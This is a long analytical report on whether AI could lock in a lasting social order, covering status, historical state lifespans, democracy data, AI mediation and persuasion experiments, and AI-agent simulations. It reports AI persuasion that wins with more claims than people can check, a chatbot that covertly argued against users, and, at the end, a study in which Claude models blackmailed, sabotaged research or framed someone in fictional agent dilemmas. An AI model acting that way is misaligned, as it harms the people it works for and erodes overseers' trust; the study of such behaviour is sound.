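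However, comfort after a bad week is very different from standing in a community. The participants could still get acknowledgement from friends and colleagues, and most of the experiments involved only a single reply. None tested whether AI praise would satisfy someone who wanted to be recognised as superior. Such a person would probably gain little from praise that was equally available to everyone else.

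### More ladders and cheaper contests

More kinds of status would let more people rank highly in at least one. If a person's ranks in different kinds of status were unrelated, they would have a 10% chance of being in the top tenth in any given one, a 52% chance of being there in at least one of seven, and an 88% chance in at least one of twenty. But health, looks and talent help with many kinds of status at once, so the same people would often rank highest.

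People who lose one source of status don't always find another. Stevenson describes men whose standing depended on physical work and a steady wage. When those jobs disappeared, many withdrew from their roles as partners, fathers and neighbours. Her account of housewives is somewhat more encouraging, since many women eventually built new identities through education, civic life and paid work. But that took decades, and paid work will be less available after AGI.

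Some activities that give people a sense of worth involve little ranking, so a society could expand them without anyone losing rank. Stevenson cites a survey of 132 countries in which people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Greater religiosity accounted for the difference. In Japanese data, *ikigai*, a sense of what makes life worth living, is more closely associated with volunteering and community life than with income.

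The contests that remain could also use up fewer resources. In a seaside town, a tax that took half of every payment for a sea view would leave the same households in the same houses, because the number of houses is fixed. The government could spend the revenue on something that benefited everyone. This remedy would not work for contests over political power.

### Changing the wants themselves

If wants do not run out by themselves, people might change them, as they already do to some extent. The explanations Crafts lists for long working hours include advertising that changed people's preferences and spending to keep up with or outdo others. Keynes hoped for a change in the opposite direction, through a new moral code that treated the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Drugs, brain implants or direct editing of uploaded minds might change wants faster and more completely.

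Such a treatment would have to change what people want, not just how they feel. In the smartphone study, the happiest people showed the steepest rise in happiness at high incomes, so we can't assume that happy people stop wanting more. A drug that only improved people's mood might leave them competing as hard as before, while one that kept their standards from rising as they grew richer might bring satiation.

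Voluntary treatment would tend to miss the people who matter most, those who badly want to dominate others. Suppose there are 10 of them in a population of 1,000. If 90% of the others take the treatment but only one of the 10 does, 108 people remain untreated, and 9 of them want to dominate. Their share of those still competing rises from 1% to over 8%.

Compulsory treatment would avoid this problem but would require an authority strong enough to impose it on everyone, including its own leaders. Those leaders would have a reason to exempt themselves. They would also decide which wants counted as a disorder, and could easily classify the wish to replace them as one.

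People who have lost their desire for status will probably be glad to be rid of it, just as successors designed to support a regime would sincerely support it, so their approval afterwards would not settle the matter. Consent given beforehand is better evidence, but only if people understand the change and can refuse it without losing their income or place in society. Children could not give such consent, so their parents, or whoever advised the parents, would choose for them.

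The choice might also happen without any treatment. People who talk to AI systems every day may gradually come to want what those systems encourage, whether that is a larger house or a quieter life. The companies that train the systems would then influence how easily people are satisfied, perhaps without intending to. A company that earned money from advertising would have little reason to encourage its users to be content with what they have.

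## The historical record of lasting institutions

Every government so far has relied on mortal people, and nearly all have had rivals. History shows how long institutions last under those conditions and which causes of failure AI would have to remove. It can't show directly how long institutions would last if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials.

### How long states have lasted

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman analysed the lifespans of 42 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. As Kemp explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), Arbesman found that an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age, so it was as likely to fall at 20 years old as at 200.

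Kemp considered this sample too small and built a database of more than 440 states. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, applied survival analysis to 324 premodern states from that database, measuring what fraction of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. This risk rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off. The average lifespan was about 200 years, and a second database of 291 polities gave a similar pattern, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that the pattern held in Europe, the Americas and China.

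An average lifespan of 200 years implies a yearly risk of about 0.5%, if a state has the same chance of ending every year. At that rate, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 50,000 times lower.

MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use each period in power to make the next one safer, would make the risk fall with age. Among premodern states, the risk levelled off instead. Yet the average risk should fall even if no state becomes safer, because the fragile ones end sooner. Suppose half of all states have a yearly risk of 1% and the other half 0.2%. The average starts at 0.6%, but after 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.33%. If the average stays level, then, individual states may still be growing weaker.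 Premodern rulers had none of the tools MacAskill has in mind, but long experience of power did not make up for that.

Nobody has established why the risk rises. Resilience quotes researchers who suggest several causes, including growing inequality, conflict within the elite, environmental damage, and disease in crowded cities. One sign of ageing is slower recovery from shocks. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the last. If these problems are to blame, perfect digital records of a founder's intentions would not prevent them, because a government can know exactly what its founder intended and still be damaged by exhausted soil and resentful elites.

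### What counts as an ending

Kemp's database records an ending whenever experts agree that a state's form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. These endings include the total breakdown of a society, Rome's change from republic to empire, and a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. The database also leaves out city-states, and Kemp excluded the long-lived Papal States and Venetian Empire because his rules bar polities with doubtful statehood or uncertain dates.

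These choices matter because an end-state concerns basic values and institutions, which can outlive the state that created them. The philosopher Joseph Heath points out in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) that a thousand years after Rome fell, European schoolboys were still memorising Cicero, and Roman law was still in force across large regions. A state's values can also change while the state survives. England has had a monarchy for most of the past thousand years, but the monarch, who once ruled the country, now has a largely ceremonial role, such as opening parliament.

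According to a University of Exeter account of Scheffer's study, some societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". If that is typical, the oldest institutions are poor models for an end-state, because they lasted by changing.

### Outside intervention

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have destabilised governments: intervention by outsiders, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues argue that none of them need apply after AGI, so past instability is not strong evidence that stability is impossible.

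Invasion is the most obvious kind of intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other states destroyed it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier.

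Tokugawa Japan shows how a settlement can depend on isolation. Japanese armies used guns heavily in the civil wars of the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, restricted contact with foreigners and, according to the history by Jared Diamond that Finnveden and colleagues cite, suppressed firearms almost completely. Diamond probably overstates the change, since villagers kept guns for hunting and protecting crops, but warfare with guns did largely cease. For about two centuries, no domain was in a position to gain by rearming, and no foreign power forced Japan to rearm. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to re-equip. In 1868, rebellious domains with modern weapons overthrew the shogunate.

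The Japanese never forgot how to make guns. Their restraint lasted as long as nobody powerful had a reason to abandon it. This gives some support to the idea that a world government could hold back a dangerous technology for centuries, but it also suggests that a single country could not do so while others kept developing it.

AI alone would not remove this cause of instability. That would take a world government or a lasting agreement among the powers, and AI could make the period before either one more dangerous. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, describe how AI might weaken deterrence by locating nuclear launch sites that were previously safe from attack. It might also disguise where an attack came from, or let automated border systems start a war by accident. They also suggest that AI could improve translation between rivals and help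 them write commitments that each can rely on. Finnveden and colleagues add that a world government has been technically possible only for a short time, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence about the future.

### Ageing and succession

Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later Nikita Khrushchev denounced him to the party. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping was opening the economy to markets. Both states survived the change of leader but abandoned policies that their former leaders had killed people to defend.

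AI could remove this cause more completely than the others, because software does not have to age and medicine might stop people from ageing. But an institution that kept upgrading its AI systems might face a new form of succession, with a handover every few months instead of once in a generation.

Succession can also help institutions improve. In a democracy, new generations bring new opinions, and the change usually happens without violence. A society of people who never died would lose that source of correction.

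### New technology

Farming let large groups live close together, which favoured hierarchical government. Finnveden and colleagues think farming probably also made people more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press had a more sudden effect. Earlier critics of the Catholic Church had depended on preaching and handwritten texts, which the authorities could often suppress. Printers in many towns could reproduce Martin Luther's pamphlets faster than anyone could confiscate them, and Protestantism spread across much of northern Europe within a few decades.

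AI would worsen this cause of instability before removing it. Clarke and Whittlestone expect that automating research could speed up science dramatically. They think this would worsen the "pacing problem", in which law falls behind technology because companies know more than regulators, pay better salaries and lobby to keep rules that suit them. Finnveden and colleagues expect technological disruption to end at technological maturity, or sooner if one coalition became so strong that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it. Until then, each new discovery could undermine a settlement, as printing undermined the medieval Church.

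### Rebellion

Some rebellions succeed because a government's own supporters join them or stand aside. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. Machines built to obey would not have changed sides out of sympathy. But human soldiers change sides one by one, whereas an army of identical AI systems might keep obeying to the end or, after a successful hack, turn against the government all at once.

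A powerful government can still be at risk of collapse. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, model factions that choose between accepting the political order and rebelling at some loss to themselves. In their model, a little dissatisfaction usually does no harm, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once political inequality has built up. The model predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak had no precise historical data to test this prediction. It also assumes that factions have the means to rebel, which AI might take away.

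*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa. In the model, rivals annex about 70% of states. The rest collapse from within, because population growth produces more people seeking elite positions than there are positions. Large states have fewer rivals able to invade them but don't last correspondingly longer, and all the largest empires in the simulation collapse from within.

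A world government would have no foreign rivals, so if the model applied to it, internal collapse would be the main danger. AI might make that danger worse at first by replacing officials, lawyers and managers, which would leave many ambitious people without the careers they had trained for. Later, if the government no longer needed educated people to run it, their anger might matter much less.

Rebellion also depends on what people expect of each other. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* describes three things that hold an existing order in place: the interests of the elite, people's reluctance to abandon what they have invested in, and the difficulty of disagreeing with a majority. But once distrust takes hold, it can spread from person to person as conformity did. An AI system that supplied most people's news could slow this spread, or start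 it by losing their trust.

### Democracy since 1989

More than three decades of evidence now bear on Fukuyama's 1989 forecast that nobody would improve on the idea of liberal democracy.

The fullest data come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections with checks on the government and the rule of law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the world average both with every country counted equally and with countries weighted by population. The equally weighted average peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10%, to its 1995 level. The population-weighted average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level. The average country is therefore still more democratic than when Fukuyama wrote, but the population-weighted average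 has lost nearly all its gains since the 1970s.

At the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. The share of people living in democracies had fallen from 50% in 2005 to 26%, and only 7% lived in liberal democracies. India has about 18% of the world's population, so its reclassification as an autocracy accounts for much of the fall. But the decline is also broad, since the number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025, while the number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18.

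Wealth and long experience have not reliably protected democracies. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. Their measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, although elections remained stable. Expert ratings involve judgement, but International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) also reports overall stagnation and declines in the credibility of elections, the effectiveness of legislatures and freedom of expression.

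Fukuyama's claim was about ideas, and part of it has held up better than these figures suggest. According to Re: Russia, 57 of the 92 autocracies are electoral autocracies, whose rulers restrict competition but still hold elections. That suggests they have found no better way to claim legitimacy. But the other 35 are closed autocracies, and their 2.3 billion people slightly outnumber the population of all the world's democracies. Meanwhile, 18 countries are becoming more democratic, 10 of which are reversing an earlier decline, and 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed.

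In *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, Klimm (2022) tries to calculate where such movements lead. He uses the Polity5 dataset, which scores countries on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy for each year from 1800 to 2018, to estimate the probability of moving from each score to every other. Repeating those yearly moves eventually produces a mixture of regimes whose proportions stay the same. In a simpler version with only democracies and autocracies, if 1% of democracies fail each year and 2% of autocracies democratise, the world settles at two democracies for every autocracy, because at that ratio equal numbers of countries move in each direction.

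In Klimm's long-run mix of regimes, 46% of countries are full democracies, 28% are autocracies and the rest are in between. Half of all full democracies become autocracies within 244 years, and half of all full autocracies become democratic within 69 years. This is not an end-state, because individual countries keep changing even though the proportions are stable. The result is consistent with Fukuyama's view that full democracy is the most durable kind of regime.

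The model has serious limits. It treats countries as independent, although revolutions often spread, and it extrapolates a lifespan of 244 years from 219 years of data. Klimm thinks data from this period probably exaggerate the tendency to democratise, because incomes rose so much. The method also gives every possible change at least a tiny probability, even if it has never happened. This rules out a permanent regime by assumption, so the model is not independent evidence that none could exist.

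### Convergence under competition

Heath argues that a different kind of convergence has taken place over the past century, with almost every society coming to accept a market economy and a bureaucratic state as the only desirable structure. Societies with effective institutions become richer or militarily stronger, and others copy those institutions or have them forced on them. Cultures that don't fit these institutions gradually change or disappear. Strong family loyalty, for example, makes it hard to run a bureaucracy, because officials favour their relatives. Heath denies that this is Westernisation, since Western cultures had to adapt too.

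He offers no measurements, and a century that included the rise and fall of Soviet central planning is a short time to judge by. But the decline of democracy does not contradict his account, because markets and bureaucracy can exist without democracy, as they do in China. His account and V-Dem's data together suggest that states have converged more reliably on institutions that produce wealth and power than on those that give citizens equal recognition.

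Convergence of this kind lasts only as long as competition favors it. States may resemble one another because those that differ fall behind, and they will then change together as soon as something else works better. In 1900 every major army had cavalry, because an army without it was at a disadvantage. Within a few decades machine guns and tanks had removed the advantage, and armies gave cavalry up. If governments run by AI outcompeted those run by people, human bureaucracies could be replaced in the same way.

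Convergence also does not end rivalry between cultures. Heath argues that once all large modern cultures support equally effective institutions, they can compete only on how well they spread. He contrasts Confucianism, which spread mainly through the strong states it helped build, with Christianity, which was less effective at producing stable states but sent out missionaries.

Heath's essay is about the science-fiction novels of Iain M. Banks, in which AI systems have ended scarcity and run a society called the Culture. Its citizens lack nothing except a feeling of being useful, so they try to convert other civilisations to their way of life. This leads to a war with a religious empire in which more than 851 billion die. Heath thinks the war is so destructive because defeat would take away the belief that gives each side's life its purpose. The novels describe one way value systems could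 remain rivals after AI has solved every material problem, though fiction is not evidence that this would happen.

AI could even reverse the convergence. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that quotes Heath at length, Hammond says he thinks AI might revive close-knit communities, which could take back practical work that markets and welfare states now do.

### A record without AI

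The database of premodern states is too small to test claims about millions of years. It covers 324 states that lasted about 200 years on average, or roughly 65,000 years of government in total. Even if none of those states had fallen in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk of collapse was below about 1 in 22,000. The sample also contains no state that governed the whole world or could do without human supporters, the two conditions the engineering argument relies on.

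The record is more useful for showing how much AI would have to reduce the risk of a state ending. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four causes on Forethought's list contributes an equal share of a 0.5% yearly risk. Eliminating three of them would leave a yearly risk of 0.125%, and the average state would last 800 years. Removing 99% of the risk from all four would extend that to 20,000 years. A 90% chance of lasting a million years would require removing about 99.998% of the total risk, without adding comparable risks from hacking, accidental wars or disloyal AI.

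The causes interact, which could make the task easier or harder. The Spanish needed local allies to conquer the Aztecs, and an American fleet helped Japanese rebels overthrow the shogun, so a world without outsiders might also have fewer successful rebellions. But new technology contributes to several of the other causes, and AI is likely to produce much of it before any settlement is in place.

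## Experiments with AI mediators and simulated societies

Researchers can give an AI mediator to some small groups and not to others, or fill a simulated parliament with AI agents and vary its rules, although they cannot rerun history with AI systems in place of officials.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that they had built at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The machine deals with each member of a group privately, so the members never argue face to face. A round takes about 15 minutes:

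1. Each of about five people writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these paragraphs to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The machine combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. It repeats the process to produce several winning drafts, which it shows to the group.
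5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the one that comes first.
6. The machine drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account and holds new simulated elections. The members rank the results, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule can change which draft wins. Suppose two members of a group of five rank three drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. But in head-to-head votes, B beats both A and C by three to two. The Schulze method, which Tessler and colleagues suggest in a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), compares drafts in pairs and would choose B. It therefore favours a compromise that most people prefer to each alternative, even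 if few rank it first.

### What the machine achieved

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a group member whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals and had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed more strongly with them after the researchers adjusted for length.

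Tessler and colleagues measured how divided each group was by subtracting the percentage on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. The difference rose by about eight points after mediation, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. The difference did not change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. In a group of five with no neutral members, one person joining the majority raises the difference by 40 points, so one such switch in every five groups, or one person in 25, would produce an average rise of eight points.

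Participants reported that their views did not change in 60% of rounds and moved towards the group's opinion in 30%. The procedure may matter more than the AI, because views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The AI's clearest advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those written after criticism. People's own views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

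The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The machine used a language model far weaker than those of late 2026, so newer mediators may write better statements. The experiments measured opinions immediately after the discussions, so they do not show whether agreement lasts.

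### From five people to a society

Agreement is harder to reach among millions of people than among five. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues warn that an AI mediator designed to win approval from a very large group might write short, bland statements. People would also struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included any that the model had invented. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. Residents could inspect the statement at every level.

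Working in stages could distort the result. If each stage followed its majority, a view held by 6 of the 10 people at 6 of the 10 tables in 6 of the 10 clusters could win with only 216 supporters out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight on average than majority rule would, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues for guarantees of minority influence in every possible deliberation. It also questions whether 16 drafts per simulated election are enough to find the best common ground.

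Human attention is another limit, because people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Many more people could then take part, but they might never hear the reasons for a compromise their representative accepted.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a more modest use of AI, in which people think through their views with an AI guide before talking to one another. The gap between the most extreme opinions in each group narrowed by 0.56 on the study's scale, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 after two other forms of preparation. The average direction of opinion change was the same in all three conditions, which suggests the guide did not push people towards one side.

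Some critics object to the goal of maximising approval. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports, Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that maximises approval may work against what he valued. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting rule each reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Whoever made those choices for a society's mediator would have some influence over every agreement it produced.

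### A constitution from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked the public to help write the rules for an AI system. Their method builds on constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles and developers use the results to train it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project.

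About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Anthropic (2023) reports high consensus on most statements, although the software identified two separate opinion groups. The researchers turned the results into a constitution of 75 principles and trained a model on it. Huang and colleagues found that the model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tasks.

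This shows that developers can turn public opinion into working rules for an AI system, but it is weaker evidence that the public agreed to those rules. The average participant voted on 34 statements, about 3% of those contributed, before the constitution existed. Someone might approve of principles protecting privacy and public safety but object to how the model balances them. A different sample, or the same people ten years later, might choose different principles, so a society would have to decide how often to repeat the exercise.

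### Endorsing, believing and accepting

People can endorse a group statement without giving up their own position. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may do so because the statement describes their disagreement fairly. Two neighbours could endorse a statement that most of the group wants a higher minimum wage but some members fear job losses, and then vote for opposing parties.

The mediation experiments recorded positions on particular policies, so they cannot show whether anyone's basic values changed. Someone who comes to favour a smaller prison population may have learned something new about prisons while caring about safety and fairness as much as before. If so, further information could change that person's mind again.

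Accepting a decision one dislikes may matter more for stability than either of these. Democracies survive disagreement because defeated parties leave office and their supporters keep paying taxes. The groups in the Habermas Machine experiments only discussed policies, so nobody had to live with an unwelcome result. Participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure, which might make people more willing to accept losing. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* treats long-term acceptance as an open question, partly because people who never meet have little chance to build trust.

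In Argyle (2025), persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on democratic reciprocity, the respect for political opponents on which peaceful competition depends. Opponents' views may therefore move closer without either side becoming more willing to be governed by the other. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that certain groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation, and a settlement would need those groups too.

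A stronger test would have groups divide something valuable, such as real money, and give the losers a chance to break the agreement months later. An AI mediator could help rival powers draft a treaty, but they would still need a way to enforce it.

### Agreement through persuasion

AI can also produce agreement by persuading everyone to take the same side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with lay people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

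AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed. These limits reduced the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A society could therefore agree on something because an AI system had given people more reasons than they could check.

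Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later and found that AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If it fell by the same proportion each month for ten months, it halved about every 3.6 months. A government that relied on such persuasion would have to keep repeating it. AI would make that cheap, but a rival could use the same methods to argue the other side.

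Covert persuasion had much less effect in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had changed opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people outside a study can avoid conversations meant to persuade them.

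Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This evidence comes from societies where people can ignore a chatbot or consult another source. It is a weaker guide to what could happen under a state that controlled every AI system its citizens used and had decades to influence them.

How long an agreement lasts may depend on whether it rests on reasons. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. One practical test is whether the effect persists after people learn what the AI is trying to do.

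The results of that test are mixed. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Nor did removing the instruction to persuade, as long as the AI still supplied facts and counterarguments. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people a chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions reduced its influence on all 60 political issues tested. The results may differ because facts can settle more of an argument about a conspiracy theory than one about a tax, but the two studies also disclosed different things. If an agreement depended on people not knowing how they had reached it, a single leak could undo it.

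*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI could reduce people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could increase it. If this holds more widely, persuasive AI could help weaken people's existing loyalties without making them equally loyal to a new settlement.

### A parliament of AI agents

Simulations let researchers change a whole constitution, which they could hardly do in a real country. For *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) built a society of 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media outlet and a mediator. Each run lasted ten legislative sessions. The researchers gave the agents traumatic memories, hidden agendas and words that would make them lose their temper, then introduced a budget crisis and a water shortage.

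They compared different rules for this society. Under a minimal charter, the agents had few constraints and debated freely. Another charter instructed legislators and the executive to put public welfare first and include minorities. In some runs, an AI mediator also looked for compromises. The main measure was a "Power-Preservation Index", which a program calculated by searching speeches, bills and media reports for language about topics like suppressing opponents or bypassing the legislature.

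| Measure | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that good institutions can align a society of AI agents. But the researchers included the charter in the agents' instructions, told them to protect minorities, and then counted how often they proposed to suppress opponents. The lower score under the charter therefore partly reflects how well language models follow instructions. An agent that plotted in polite language could also score well. Real politicians may know a constitution well and still break it when they expect to gain.

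The design leaves other explanations open. The published comparison has no case with a mediator and the minimal charter, so it cannot show what mediation does without the fuller charter. All three cases also use the same electoral system. The researchers ran each version only a few times, as they acknowledge, and chose crises to provoke the fears they had written into the agents. Most importantly for the question of a stable end-state, they fixed the charter for each run, so the experiment did not test whether agents able to repeal it would have kept it.

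### Too little governance and too much

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses equations instead of language models to describe how humans and AI systems benefit from each other, come into conflict and change over time in physical, psychological and social settings. Governance acts as a control that steadies the system. Chakraborty proves that, under certain assumptions, the system has a single equilibrium and approaches it from any starting point.

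In the simulations, moderate governance leads to a high coexistence score and very little domination. With too little governance, one side may dominate the other, or both may get stuck in a relationship that benefits them only slightly. Too much governance suppresses "developmental freedom", the room humans and AI systems have to develop.

A simpler model, which is not Chakraborty's, shows how such a result can follow from the way a modeller defines success. Let *g* be the amount of governance, from 0 to 1. Suppose domination is (1 − g)², lost freedom is g², and *k* is the weight the modeller gives to lost freedom. The score for coexistence is then

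1 − (1 − g)² − kg²

and the best amount of governance is 1/(1 + k). If *k* is 1, the best amount is 0.5, and both no governance and complete governance score zero. If *k* is 9, the best amount falls to 0.1. If the modeller leaves freedom out, so that *k* is 0, complete governance is best. The equations cannot tell anyone which value of *k* is right, because that is a moral judgement.

Chakraborty's model is far more detailed, but it also includes governance and developmental freedom from the start. It shows that a stable middle is consistent with a particular set of assumptions. To estimate how much governance a real society needs, researchers would have to measure how rules affect domination and freedom. The model does not specify who would keep governance at the right level if a powerful group could gain by changing it.

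### When existing preferences support a bad equilibrium

Even a perfect mediator would start from what people currently want. *Position*, which describes values and institutions as a joint equilibrium, argues that this is dangerous where the two support each other in harmful ways. Its examples include *wasta*, the use of personal connections to obtain jobs and services, which is a reasonable response to an unfair system but also keeps it unfair. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said that getting a job through connections was common.

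Suppose a fraction *p* of job applicants follow the official rules. An applicant who follows them gains 10*p*, because the rules work well only when others respect them, while one who uses connections gains 4 + 2*p*. Following the rules is the better option only if *p* is above 0.5. If 40% of applicants follow them, an applicant gains 4 by following the rules and 4.8 by using connections. An AI adviser that told everyone the better option would then lead them all to use connections, and each would gain 4 instead of the 10 they could have gained if everyone had followed the rules.

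If the adviser refused to help people use connections, and a third of those who used them switched to following the rules, 60% of applicants would follow the rules. The payoff would then be 6 for following the rules and 5.2 for using connections, so the remaining applicants would start to switch out of self-interest, moving the group towards the better equilibrium. This invented example assumes that many people depend on the adviser and have no alternative that is more willing to help them use connections.

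*Position* similarly proposes training AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and letting it adapt to local values only within those limits. It also argues that deliberation alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because people who all accept a harmful practice may agree to continue it. The Habermas Machine has this weakness. It does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead it to produce an ill-informed statement.

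One objection to the proposal that the paper discusses is that users may abandon an honest adviser for one that helps them get what they want, so competition could favour the AI that reinforces the old pattern. The paper replies that developers already treat flattery as a defect even though users reward it. Another objection is that the proposed limits reflect one culture's values. The paper answers that people can check accuracy against facts and competence against results, whereas support for bribery only reflects what a population prefers. But someone still has to decide which results count, and it is a separate moral question whether making today's values permanent is wrong.

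Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also doubt that training AI on people's preferences will reliably help them flourish. They recommend many centres of oversight, AI systems that communities can customise, and continual adaptation. These measures would make it harder for one flawed set of values to become permanent, but would rule out a full end-state, because communities could keep revising what their AI systems encouraged.

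## What present AI systems and AI rivalry show

A permanent settlement run by AI systems would be possible only if developers gave those systems lasting values and rival companies and states stopped racing. Experiments and events in 2026 provide some evidence on both conditions.

An institution could keep reloading a stored model, as MacAskill proposes, or it could keep training its AI to cope with a changing world, though that training might change the AI's values.

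### Values in unfamiliar situations

A stored model is useful to a permanent institution only if its values carry over to situations its developers never considered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale with Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, a model working as an agent had the chance to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

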